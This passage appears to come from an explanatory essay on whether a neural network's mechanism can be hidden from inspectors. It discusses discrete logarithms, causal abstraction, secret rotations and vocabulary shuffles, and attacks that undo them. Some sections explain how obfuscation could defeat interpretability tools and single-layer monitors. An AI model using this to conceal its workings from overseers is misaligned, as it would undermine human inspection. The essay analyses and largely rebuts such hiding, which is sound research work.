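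Giving the network the exponent *y* as its input would not hide its algorithm. The network would only need to compare *y* with the two ends of the labelled range, which takes a few neurons, and an inspector who sees the same inputs could read both ends from the weights. If the trainer feeds *y* to the network but shows the inspector *g*^*y*, the secret is in the data pipeline, not the network.

Another option is to build a key into the weights. The standard example is the cube root modulo a product of two primes. Modulo 33, which is 3 × 11, the cube of 5 is 26, and raising 26 to the power 7 gives 5 again. The same exponent works for every number that has no factor in common with 33. Someone who knows the two primes can quickly calculate this exponent, which is the key *d*. For large secret primes, nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find *d* from their product, and RSA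 encryption depends on this difficulty. Gyurik and Dunjko describe "the inverse of cubing" as an obfuscated form of "raise to the power *d*", because both describe the same function but only the second is easy to evaluate.

They also constructed a problem in which the rule is hard to identify. Each rule raises its input to a secret power *d* modulo a product of two primes. Anyone who has *d* can compute the rule, but if cube roots are hard to compute for a certain class of moduli, no efficient learner can find a working version of it from examples. A small network could compute the rule, and someone who saw only its inputs and outputs could not reproduce it. But the inspector also has the weights. If the network uses the usual method of repeated squaring, each bit of *d* determines whether a multiplication follows a squaring, so the inspector can read *d* from the wiring. Hiding a built-in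 key such as *d* from someone who has the whole program is a problem of program obfuscation.

Finally, a network could take two 600-digit numbers and return their product modulo *p*, using something like long multiplication followed by division with remainder. In exponent coordinates, this network performs an addition. No one can compute those coordinates, but no one needs them to understand the network, because it is already legible as multiplication. The same is true of any network that only adds exponents or multiplies them by known constants. For example, if *x* and *y* have exponents *a* and *b*, then 2*a* + 3*b* is the exponent of *x*²*y*³, which is just as short a description. So a computation that is simple in coordinates no one can compute may also have a simple description that doesn't use them.

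### How large would the group have to be?

The modulo 113 network doesn't need to compute logarithms because its embedding has a row for every number. This works only when *p* is small enough to store such a table. The table has *p* − 1 rows for the nonzero numbers, so an inspector can list all the powers of *g* with about as much work as reading the table once.

Finding a single logarithm is faster still. Daniel Shanks's baby-step giant-step method takes about 2√*p* steps. For 113, the unknown exponent can be written as 11*i* + *j*, where *i* and *j* are between 0 and 10. The method lists 3^*j* for all eleven values of *j*, then repeatedly divides the number whose logarithm is wanted by 3¹¹ until the result appears in the list. Starting from 5, this happens after seven divisions, when the result is 51 = 3⁶, so the exponent is 11 × 7 + 6 = 83.

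If a model with a trillion weights used all of them for such a table, with one weight per row, the prime could be at most about a trillion. Shanks's method would then find any logarithm in about two million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. Hiding is possible only if the group is exponentially larger than the network. The network then cannot have a row for each member and must work with digits instead.

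In 1997, Victor Shoup proved that Shanks's method is nearly the best possible for algorithms that work in every group. In his model, the members of the group have random names, and an algorithm can only multiply or invert members it already has, which gives it the name of the result. It starts with *g* and a second member whose exponent *y* is unknown. Every member it can reach has an exponent of the form *ay* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are known. The names reveal something about *y* only when two different expressions have the same name. If the group has a prime number *q* of members, any two expressions coincide for at most one value of *y*. After *m* operations there are roughly *m*²/2 pairs of expressions, so the chance that any pair has coincided is at most about *m*²/(2*q*). To have a good chance of success, *m* must be close to the square root of *q*. For other groups, the bound depends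 on the largest prime factor of the group's size, as Pohlig and Hellman's method would suggest.

A network could do better by doing a long calculation during training and storing some of the results in its weights. Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dmitry Kogan showed in 2018 that, in Shoup's model, *S* × *T*² has to be at least about *q*, where *S* is the size of the stored advice and *T* is the number of steps each logarithm takes. With a trillion stored entries and a group of about 2²⁵⁶ members, each logarithm would still take around 10³² steps. This supports the belief that no practical network could compute such logarithms, but only for methods that treat the group as a black box.

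In a real group, an inspector sees actual numbers instead of the random names in Shoup's model, and numbers modulo *p* can be split into prime factors. Modulo 113, for example, 2 is 3^12 and 5 is 3^83, so 10 must be 3^95. The best published methods for large primes collect many such relations to find the logarithms of small primes, and then combine them. These methods take far fewer steps than the square root of *p*, though they still don't run in polynomial time. In 2019, Fabrice Boudot and colleagues used one to compute discrete logarithms modulo a 240-digit prime. Because of these methods, systems that work modulo a prime use moduli of 2,048 bits or more, while systems based on elliptic curves, whose groups consist of points on a curve, have relied on groups of about 256 bits.

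### Does the last layer hide the input?

A network can avoid computing discrete logarithms by computing powers instead, which is easy. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, use this to argue that some networks have activations that nobody can decode. Their example network takes a prime *p*, a primitive root *g* and an exponent *x*, and outputs *g*^*x* modulo *p*. They assume that its final layer uses an optimal code, which keeps only the bits needed for the answer, with no "leaks" about the input. The layer then contains *g*^*x* modulo *p* and nothing else about *x*, so recovering *x* from it would require computing a discrete logarithm.

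The argument is valid for that layer, and a feasible network can compute this function, unlike Liu and colleagues' labels. But the argument has little bearing on an inspector who has the whole network. The last layer conceals the exponent *x*, which is an input that the inspector already has. Earlier layers must hold the bits of *x* in some form in order to use them, and the inspector can follow those bits as they determine which powers the network multiplies. This mechanism is repeated squaring, a textbook algorithm.

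Someone who sees only the last layer can still learn something about *x*. It is easy to compute from *g*^*x* whether *x* is even or odd, and the rest of *x* is also easy to compute if *p* − 1 has only small factors. Marshall and Kirchner require hard primes, which rules out the small-factor case but still reveals whether *x* is even or odd. They also propose a stronger version in which the network encrypts its input with a public key, using a system that protects every bit. The last layer would then no longer reveal that bit, but the earlier layers would still contain the unencrypted message.

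The assumption of an optimal code is also doubtful for trained networks. In a transformer, information about the input can remain in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it. Marshall and Kirchner themselves measured an image network and found that its code was neither highly redundant nor as dense as possible. They explain that noise during training, such as randomly switching off neurons, favours redundancy. They did not train a network on the exponentiation task, and their argument requires only that such a network exists.

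Their example does show a limit of methods that examine one layer at a time. A monitor that had only the last layer's activations could not work out the exponent that produced them, however simple the network's algorithm was.

### How secure is the assumption?

A large quantum computer would remove this hardness, because in 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that computes discrete logarithms in polynomial time. To find the exponent *y* for which *g*^*y* = *x*, the algorithm computes *g*^*a* × *x*^*b* for many pairs (*a*, *b*) at once. This value depends only on *a* + *yb*, so it repeats in a regular pattern whose direction depends on *y*. A quantum version of the Fourier transform detects that pattern.

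Liu and colleagues used Shor's algorithm to build a quantum learner for their labels. It represents each number *x* by a quantum state that combines *x*, *xg*, *xg*² and so on, forming an arc of the circle that starts at *x*. The overlap between two arcs measures how close their exponents are. With a probability of at least two thirds, an ordinary classifier given these overlaps finds the cut and predicts at least 99% of the labels correctly. An inspector with a quantum computer could use the same arcs to see the pattern. If someone deployed this classifier, inspectors without a quantum computer could also discover its mechanism by reading the program and recognising Shor's algorithm in it.

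In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a quantum computer would need 20 million noisy qubits to factor a 2,048-bit number, a problem closely related to computing discrete logarithms. In 2025, Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million.

Ordinary computers may also be getting closer to solving some of these problems. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5, 2026, that the unnamed weaknesses they found do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, which rest on different mathematics. They also said the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's papers on lattices. The companies are withholding their methods.

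Outside reports point to elliptic curves. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported on December 3 that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had taken new guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) as a sign that 256-bit curves might be broken. By December 5, the mathematician John D. Cook was asking how strong such curves would be if the rumours were true (*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, 2026). Three days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI had largely reproduced it in November. None of these reports establishes how fast an attack would be. US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, and Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs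 in Cryptography*, thinks "cracked" is the wrong word.

The reported weakness in elliptic curves may not affect discrete logarithms modulo a large prime, which Liu and colleagues use. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, quotes the NSA's advice to fall back on an approved list from 2015 where newer methods are not yet available. That list includes key exchange modulo primes of at least 3,072 bits, as well as a 384-bit elliptic curve. This is indirect evidence, and Wang's theory that the agency already knew of the weakness is speculation. If the reports are right, they also weaken the case for relying on Shoup's bound, because well-chosen elliptic curves were the practical groups for which no published method for ordinary computers did much better than a black-box algorithm.

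A weakness like this would matter more for a hidden mechanism than for many encrypted connections. A website operator can switch to a new system to protect future messages, but nobody can change the weights in copies of a network that other people already hold. Anything hidden in those copies by a discrete logarithm would become readable once one inspector had a good enough algorithm or quantum computer.

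## When does the relabelling do the computing itself?

The relabellings described so far revealed a pattern already in the network. A relabelling can also add an algorithm that the network never runs. Suppose a network only copies its input through three hidden layers to its output, so an input of 2 stays 2. We rename the number in each hidden layer by multiplying it by 3 modulo 7, once in the first layer, twice in the second and three times in the third. The hidden layers then read 6, 4 and 5. Under these names, the network multiplies by 3 three times and then by 6, which returns 2. This description is correct for all six nonzero remainders, and anyone can undo the renaming, but the renaming does all the multiplying.

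If we allow every relabelling, almost any network counts as implementing almost any algorithm, so it means nothing to say that a particular algorithm is hidden in it.

Philosophers discussed this problem long before interpretability researchers did, as Geiger, Harding and Icard recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued around 1990 that if an object runs a program whenever someone can match the object's states to the program's, then almost everything runs almost every program. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also match the program's parts, and that the match must cover what would happen if those parts were in different states. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise.

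### Testing a match by intervention

Causal abstraction compares a network with a proposed algorithm by changing both in corresponding ways. In one example task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm computes *B*₁, which records whether the first pair matches, and *B*₂, which does the same for the second pair. It answers yes if *B*₁ and *B*₂ agree.

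Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network for this task. If the numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂ stand for the first two objects, one neuron computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and another computes *x*₂ − *x*₁, with negative results replaced by 0. Both neurons are 0 if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they don't, so together they represent *B*₁.

To test this, we take one input in which both pairs match and another in which the first pair differs. If we run the algorithm on the first input but copy in the value of *B*₁ from the second, its answer changes from yes to no. We then copy the activations of the two neurons in the same way and check whether the network's answer also changes to no. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing scores about 50%.

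Trained networks rarely have dedicated neurons for each variable. In one network trained on this task, researchers found no neurons that played the roles of *B*₁ and *B*₂, but after rotating a layer's activations, they found directions that did. The test therefore first converts the activations into new coordinates, using an invertible function called an alignment map. The experimenter swaps some of these coordinates, converts the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. Distributed alignment search trains the map to maximize the accuracy.

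The copying network passes such a test perfectly. If we change its second hidden layer from 2 to 3, the name of that state changes from 4 to 6. The next name is then 4 and the output is 3, as they should be under the multiplication algorithm.

### Any algorithm in almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. They make five assumptions:

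- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, as all texts do.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
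- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has an alignment map with which the network passes every swap test.

In the proof, a layer's activations identify the input, so the map can pack the whole input into each new coordinate, using the endless digits of a real number. One can then compute *B*₁ from its coordinate by unpacking the input and comparing the first two objects. A swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces, so whoever builds the map is free to choose which activations that combination stands for. The builder chooses activations that make the network output the algorithm's answer, and must therefore already have worked out that answer.

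The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so the team also tried to find some by training small reversible networks. On the task with two pairs, a map fitted the algorithm to an untrained network with over 80% accuracy. They then turned to Pythia, a family of language models, and a task about names. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should name Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

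In another experiment, the team trained two networks to compute "(*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*)", which is equivalent to "*Q* and (*P* or *R*)". They trained one network to follow the first formula step by step and the other to follow the second, so they knew which algorithm was right for each. With linear maps, where each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, the right formula scored close to 100% in the relevant layer, while the wrong one scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With flexible maps, both formulas scored almost perfectly in both networks.

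Flexible maps sometimes failed. One proposed algorithm for the task with two pairs, which stores the first object whole, stayed near 50%. A map could fit this algorithm on 1,000 training examples, but not on 1.28 million. In the name task, a map trained on some names and tested on others failed on the untrained model but still worked perfectly on the trained one.

That last result supports Geiger and colleagues, who reply that a good explanation should predict what a system does in new situations. They accept that an untrained network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives an experimenter full control over the network. But they expect a map that doesn't reflect how the network works to fail on new inputs. Testing on new inputs is useful but not enough, because the renaming of the copying network follows a general rule and so works on every possible input.

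### Which part is the program?

A program is a list of instructions, and an interpreter is the machinery that carries them out. In *Endogenous Interpretation*, Nappa (2026) points out that the boundary between them depends on what an analyst holds fixed. The same block of memory can be a program for one machine and ordinary data for another.

An alignment map raises the same ambiguity. We can treat the network as the program and the map as a way of reading it, or treat the map as the program and the network's activations as its data. The second description fits the untrained models better, because only the map had learned anything about names.

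One way to judge whether the relabelling does the computing is to measure its length as well as the length of the model it reveals. Nappa proposes choosing the description with the smallest total length and allowing only a small family of relabellings. The proposal is about scrambled computer programs, and Nappa describes four experiments to test it but reports no results. It also excludes cryptographic obfuscation, where a compact description exists but finding it is assumed to be computationally hard.

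Judging a relabelling only by the length of its definition fails for discrete logarithms. Suppose a network copies a 2,048-bit number *x* unchanged to its last layer. If we rename *x* as its discrete logarithm, a simple comparison gives the label that Liu and colleagues proved hard to predict. The renaming takes one line to define but is infeasible to compute. It makes the network appear to have done nearly all of that computation, although the network did no arithmetic. The swap test would also be impractical, because the experimenter would first have to find out which half of the circle a logarithm lies in.

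In Nguyen's network modulo 113, by contrast, the relabelling is a list of 112 exponents, and the network's own embedding places the numbers on its dials in that order. In general, if a map takes more computation than the network itself, the algorithm that seems to be in the network may be in the map.

### Information that an observer can use

Ordinary information theory, developed by Claude Shannon, cannot express this difference because it does not measure how much computation a task takes. In this theory, *x* and its exponent contain the same information, since each determines the other, and processing data can never add information about anything else.

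Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced Shannon's computationally unlimited observer with one who can use only a chosen class of predictors. The usable information that *X* holds about *Y* is how much knowing *X* improves the best prediction of *Y* within that class. Unlike Shannon's information, usable information can increase through computation.

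In the example of Liu and colleagues, the ordinary number *x* holds a full bit of Shannon information about its label once the cut in the circle is fixed. If discrete logarithms are hard to compute, an efficient learner can use almost none of that information when given *x*, but nearly all of it when given the exponent. A relabelling that replaces *x* with its exponent therefore creates almost a bit of usable information, and it has to compute the discrete logarithm to do so.

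A key can make hidden information usable with much less computation. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long sequence. If the generator is secure, its output looks random to every polynomial-time observer without the seed, but anyone who has the seed can quickly reproduce it. They propose two measures of what a limited observer finds in data. Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can learn, defined as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within the computing limit. Time-bounded entropy measures the part that remains unpredictable.

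Both theories measure what an observer could extract from data, which may differ from what a network uses. The copying network's last layer would hold as much information about the label even if nothing used it.

### Should the map be linear?

Many researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can directly use a variable that the previous layer stored linearly. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the largest model's performance did, while the most flexible map fitted equally well before and after training. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

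Some networks, however, store information in ways that linear maps miss. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position as the length of the vector, so symbols from several positions share a line. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues thought there was already strong evidence for nonlinear storage in neural networks. Part of the disagreement is over what "nonlinear" means. For example, language models place the days of the week on a circle. A linear map can find the plane containing the circle, but the day is an angle on the circle, which is not a linear function of the coordinates.

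Linear maps can also find mechanisms that don't exist. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose the neuron holds −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", while another direction, which does control the verb, holds −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A linear map can replace these two values with their sum and difference. Copying the sum from a sentence about one woman into a sentence about one man raises it from −4 to 2. Since the difference stays at −2, the gender value becomes 0 and the singular/plural value becomes 2, and the model now chooses a plural verb. The swap test therefore suggests that gender controls the verb, although the model uses only grammatical number. The team found similar false features in real models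 doing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also warns that even an exact match under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is represented.

Other researchers look for sparse features, only a few of which are active at a time, or for sparse spectra, in which a few frequencies carry most of the strength. Sparsity keeps a description short, but Nguyen's network was sparse only in exponent order, so an inspector who required sparsity in the usual order would have rejected a simple mechanism.

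### How much a relabelling may cost

Each of the obvious limits on the map lets some false matches through and excludes some real mechanisms:

| Limit on the map | False matches it allows | Real mechanisms it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Links between unrelated directions, such as gender and verb number | Variables stored as lengths or angles |
| Invertible and cheap | Small missing steps that the map fills in | Variables that are costly to read in any coordinates |
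| Short description | Discrete logarithms modulo a large prime | Shuffles that need a long list to undo |
| Bounded running time | Huge tables of stored answers | Variables that take longer than the limit to compute |

The conversion has to be easy to compute in both directions, because a swap test converts activations into new coordinates and back. A conversion based on discrete logarithms doesn't meet this requirement, since it is easy to compute in only one direction.

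Even a map that takes little compute can do some of the algorithm's work. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the task with two pairs that computes *B*₁ and then gets the final answer from all four objects, without computing *B*₂ as a separate step. A map can recover *B*₂ by checking whether *B*₁ equals the final answer, so the circuit appears to run the full algorithm even though the map does one of the comparisons. Limiting the map's compute doesn't prevent this, but it limits how much of the algorithm the map can carry out.

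Limiting the map to polynomial time is not strict enough. The network itself runs in polynomial time, so a map with the same limit could solve the task from the input without using the network's computation. The key's length also needs a limit, since a long enough key could contain a table of answers.

A relabelling therefore counts as revealing a hidden mechanism only if, once the key is known, converting the network's states and converting them back takes much less computation than running the network. The key must also be much shorter than a table of the network's answers, but it can be arbitrarily hard to find. The list of 112 exponents meets this standard, but discrete logarithms modulo a large, well-chosen prime do not, even for someone who knows the prime and the primitive root.

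## Can a secret shuffle or rotation hide how a network works?

Anyone who has the key can undo a shuffle or rotation with little computation, so whether it hides how a network works depends on how hard it is to find without the key. GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019, keeps 768 numbers in its residual stream for each token (a word or piece of a word). Undoing a secret rotation of these numbers takes one multiplication by a 768 × 768 matrix, which is less than 1% of the work of running the model. Undoing a shuffle takes even less work.

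### Changes that leave the function alone

Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the network's function, as long as the trainer moves each neuron's outgoing weights along with its incoming ones.

Linear steps allow many more changes of coordinates. Suppose a network multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *A* and then by a matrix *B*, with nothing in between. For any invertible matrix *R*, the trainer can replace *A* with *RA* and *B* with *BR*⁻¹. The output stays the same, because *BR*⁻¹*RA* = *BA*, but the numbers between the two steps are now mixtures of the old ones.

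A later layer can't always undo a rotation if there are ReLU units in between. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones alone, so a pair of them turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the units leave unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The only invertible linear changes that a later layer can always undo are reordering the neurons and multiplying individual neurons by positive numbers.

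The trainer can change coordinates more freely in attention. An attention head determines which earlier tokens to read by comparing a list of numbers at the current token, the query, with a list at each earlier token, the key. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If the trainer multiplies every query by *R* and every key by the inverse of *R*'s transpose, these sums don't change. The matrices that determine what the head copies work like *A* and *B* above, so the trainer can also mix the numbers passed from one to the other.

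### A rotation hides locality but not rank

In *Secret Coordinates*, a 2026 MIT report, Choi proposes using this freedom to control who can easily edit a published model. The publisher releases a rotated version that behaves normally. Someone with the key can still make simple edits, such as doubling the strength of one feature, but tools that edit one coordinate at a time work poorly for everyone else.

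In Choi's simplest case, the network computes *BAx*, and the edit rescales each of the *d* entries of *Ax* separately. The matrix *D* for this edit has the changes *s*₁, …, *s*_*d* on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. After a random rotation *R*, the edit becomes *RDR*ᵀ, and nearly all of it lies off the diagonal. If the changes add up to zero, the diagonal keeps on average only 2/(*d* + 2) of the edit's energy (the sum of its squared entries), which is 0.26% for *d* = 768.

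The proof uses the fact that each diagonal entry of *RDR*ᵀ is a weighted average of the changes, *s*₁*x*₁² + … + *s*_*d* *x*_*d*², where the *x*'s are the coordinates of a random vector of length 1. The average of *x*_*a*⁴ is 3/(*d*(*d* + 2)), and the average of *x*_*a*²*x*_*b*² for two different coordinates is 1/(*d*(*d* + 2)). Because the changes add up to zero, the products *s*_*a* *s*_*b* over all ordered pairs of different coordinates add up to minus the sum of the squared changes. The average square of each diagonal entry is therefore (3 − 1)/(*d*(*d* + 2)) times the energy of *D*, and adding these averages over the *d* entries gives 2/(*d* + 2) times that energy.

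A rotation can't hide a change that affects all features equally, since making everything 10% stronger looks the same in every coordinate system. Rotations also hide edits to larger units less well. If an edit affects each of *H* equal blocks separately, about 1/*H* of its energy stays within the blocks after a rotation, or 8% for 12 blocks. The blocks stand for attention heads, but Choi warns that mixing heads in a real transformer would usually change what it computes, because each head attends to different tokens. Rotating within a head or reordering the heads is safer. Choi checked the formulas on randomly sampled rotations and leaves tests on real transformers to future work.

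Choi writes that secret coordinates "break locality, not rank". The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, and a rotation never changes it. An edit to one feature has rank 1 both before and after the rotation, so someone without the key can write it with 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers instead of one, which is still very few. LoRA, a popular method for adapting models, already looks for low-rank edits of this kind.

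Publishing an edit could reveal the key. Anyone with the rotated model from before and after the edit can usually work out *RDR*ᵀ by comparing the two versions. If no two features changed by the same amount, the eigenvectors of this matrix (the directions it stretches without turning) are the original features.

Someone inspecting the network is in much the same position as someone editing it. A feature that used to occupy one coordinate is now spread over all 768, with a typical weight of about 0.04 in each, so looking at single coordinates reveals little. But the rotation preserves every length and angle. If the trainer rotates only the residual stream, the attention patterns and neuron values also stay exactly the same, so the inspector can still see which inputs activate a neuron and which outputs it affects.

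### A model with a shuffled vocabulary

In *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, Florencio and Barton (2025) tested how well interpretability tools work on a scrambled language model. They shuffled the ID numbers of all the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary and trained GPT-2-small from scratch on 10 billion tokens of educational web text encoded with the shuffled numbers. They compared this model with the standard GPT-2-small on sentences in which John and Mary go somewhere and John gives something away, so the next word should be "Mary".

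To find where a model computes the answer, the researchers ran it on one sentence that it completes correctly and on an altered sentence that it gets wrong. They copied activations from the first run into the second, one place at a time, and recorded which copies restored the right name. In the standard model, the important information was at the second "John" in the early layers and moved to the last token between layers 6 and 8. Later layers changed little. Two attention heads in layer 9 contributed much of the computation that produced the right name.

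The shuffled model used the same general route, but layers 9 to 11 kept changing the result, the two heads in layer 9 no longer had a consistent effect, and more heads worked against the right answer. Florencio and Barton conclude that the shuffle preserves the coarse structure of the computation but makes the details harder to trace.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the shuffle can't have caused the blurring. Before training, the embedding gives every token a random row of weights, so a token's number makes no difference. If the two models had trained on the same text from matching starting weights, they would have learned the same network, apart from the order of the rows. The differences must come from something else, such as the random start or the training text, which was not the text OpenAI had used. Two separately trained models often divide work between their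 heads differently. The results also average over only eight sentences, and an earlier part of the paper reports that the same heads matter in both models. A cleaner test would shuffle the vocabulary of one trained model, which would leave every activation unchanged.

An inspector who did not know the shuffle would still have to find out which token means "Mary". This is like solving a substitution cipher with about 50,000 symbols. The inspector could start by generating text from the model and counting how often each token appears.

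### How attackers undo a shuffle

The private computing services mentioned earlier shuffle the numbers inside the model while it runs, and their usual defence is the number of possible orders. *PermLLM* (2024), which describes one such system, calculates that even shuffling 32 attention heads gives 32! possibilities, a number with 36 digits. It also concedes that a shuffle preserves the set of values, so an attacker with exponential computing power could try every possible input until one produced the same set. (In PermLLM itself, the user sees the shuffled values, not the company that runs the model.)

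Attackers can recover a prompt from shuffled activations without an exponential amount of computation. Rahul Thomas and colleagues (2025) used the fact that a language model reads from left to right, so its activations at the first token depend on that token alone. An attacker who has the model's weights can run it on every token in the vocabulary and sort the numbers each one produces. Sorting the shuffled numbers puts them in the same order, so the attacker can identify the token by looking for a match. The same method then finds the second token, and so on. For a 20-token prompt, this takes about a million trials, while trying every possible prompt would take at least 10^94. Attacks of this kind achieved the near-perfect accuracy mentioned earlier.

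Attackers who don't account for the shuffle do much worse. According to *CENTAUR* (2024), standard attacks recovered little of the private text from shuffled activations, while the best of them recovered over 90% of it from unshuffled ones. So if an inspector's usual tools fail on a network, someone may have scrambled it.

### Finding the original coordinates

The easiest way to undo a secret change of coordinates is to compare the network with a reference, such as the original model or a close relative. Choi describes this attack as a search for the change that brings the released weights as close as possible to the public ones. For rotations, the inspector can compute this change directly with standard linear algebra. The inspector multiplies the rotated matrix *A*′ by the transpose of the original matrix *A*, splits the result into two rotations with a stretch between them, then drops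 the stretch and multiplies the two rotations to get the secret rotation *R*. For shuffles, the inspector pairs up the neurons whose weights are most similar. Standard algorithms find the best overall pairing in about *n*³ steps for *n* neurons. GPT-2-small has 3,072 neurons per layer, so matching one layer takes roughly 30 billion steps, which is feasible on a laptop.

Without a reference, the inspector can look for statistical traces of the original features. Independent component analysis relies on the fact that mixing independent quantities brings their distribution closer to a bell curve. If every feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of its fourth power is 1. For an equal mixture of *d* features, scaled to the same variance, the average is 3 − 2/*d*, which approaches the bell curve's value of 3 as *d* grows. In a rotated layer with 768 such features, the average is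 very close to 3 along a typical direction but 1 along each original feature. The inspector can start from any direction and adjust it step by step to lower the average until the direction lines up with a feature.

This method needs many samples, which the inspector can get by running the network. It also works if *R* is not a rotation, because the inspector can first rescale the data to have the same variance in every direction, which leaves only a rotation to find. It fails if the features follow bell curves, because rotating independent bell curves of equal width doesn't change the distribution of the data. Features that depend strongly on each other also cause problems.

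Networks often seem to represent more features than they have coordinates, so no rotation could give each feature its own coordinate. In that case, interpretability researchers use sparse dictionaries, which are long lists of directions trained so that each activation is approximately the sum of just a few of them. Training favors sums that are accurate and use few directions. Rotating the activations and the dictionary together changes neither the accuracy nor the number of directions used, so the best dictionary for a rotated network is the best dictionary for the original, rotated the same way. Researchers still disagree about whether such dictionaries find the features that a network uses, but a secret rotation doesn't make those features harder to find with this method.

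### A scramble from 1978

Some secret shuffles have resisted attack for much longer. The best-known is in an encryption system that Robert McEliece published in 1978, which hides an error-correcting code. Such a code adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. In a linear code, the sender multiplies a message of *k* bits by an *n* × *k* matrix *G*, modulo 2. McEliece used Goppa codes, whose algebraic structure makes errors easy to repair.

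*Improving Algorithmic Efficiency using Cryptography* (Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2025) writes the scrambled matrix as *M* = *PGS*. *S* is a random matrix that mixes the message bits, as *R* mixes the numbers between two linear layers, and *P* shuffles the positions, as one might shuffle neurons. The owner publishes *M* and keeps the structure of the code secret. To send a message, someone multiplies it by *M* and flips some of the resulting bits. The owner can correct these errors, but to everyone else the code looks random, and nobody knows an efficient way to correct errors in a random code.

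The shuffle alone would not provide this security. If an attacker guesses the right Goppa code, the Support Splitting Algorithm can confirm that it matches the public one and find the shuffle. According to *On the matrix code of quadratic relationships for a Goppa code* (2023), this guess-and-check attack was long the only known way to recover the secret key. The system relies on there being too many Goppa codes to try. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir treat *G* as fixed and public, which would give the attacker the kind of reference that makes most shuffles easy to undo.

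The code also has to leave no detectable pattern after the scramble, and most other codes fail this test. In a Reed–Solomon code, each codeword lists the values of a polynomial at *n* points. If the polynomials have degree at most 49 and *n* is 256, multiplying pairs of codewords position by position gives the values of polynomials of degree at most 98, so the products span only 99 dimensions. Products from a random code of the same size would almost always span all 256. The scramble doesn't affect this count, because *S* only changes which message goes with which codeword and *P* moves the positions of every codeword in the same way. *A Distinguisher-Based Attack on a Variant of McEliece's Cryptosystem* (2012) shows how to use such a count to recover a hidden Reed–Solomon code.

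A Goppa code starts from similar polynomials over a larger set of numbers but keeps only codewords made of 0s and 1s. This removes most of the pattern, so the product test detects Goppa codes only when they have very few redundant bits. Randriambololona (2024), in *The syzygy distinguisher*, looked for subtler patterns. Some products in a Reed–Solomon code are equal, such as 1 times *x*² and *x* times *x*. These equations have relations between them, and those relations have further relations. A scrambled Goppa code has more of these than a random code should. Counting them gave the first analysis of McEliece's system since 1978 to take less than exponential time, although it only recognises a Goppa code and doesn't recover the key.

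In June 2026, Josefsson (2026) wrote in a draft standard that the system's security had remained "remarkably stable" despite dozens of attack papers. In August, Ghoshal, Ishai, Jain and Sun published a test for scrambled Goppa codes that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than polynomial time. According to *Beyond LWE* (2026), the test would take 2¹¹⁴ to 2¹²⁴ operations for Classic McEliece, the modern version of the system, which is far too many to carry out. Attackers have recovered the keys of smaller versions published as challenges, and *Packing Stern into L2* (2026) cites one such solution. Nobody has recovered a full-size key, but estimates of the work needed to do so have fallen below the security that the designers claimed, and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency now advises against using the system in new products, as Ivezic (2026) reports in *Classic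 McEliece*.

A scramble can withstand attacks for decades and still leave a pattern that someone eventually finds. Nobody can yet recover the key, but a test that recognises the structure would be enough to defeat the strongest form of hiding.

### Permuted puzzles

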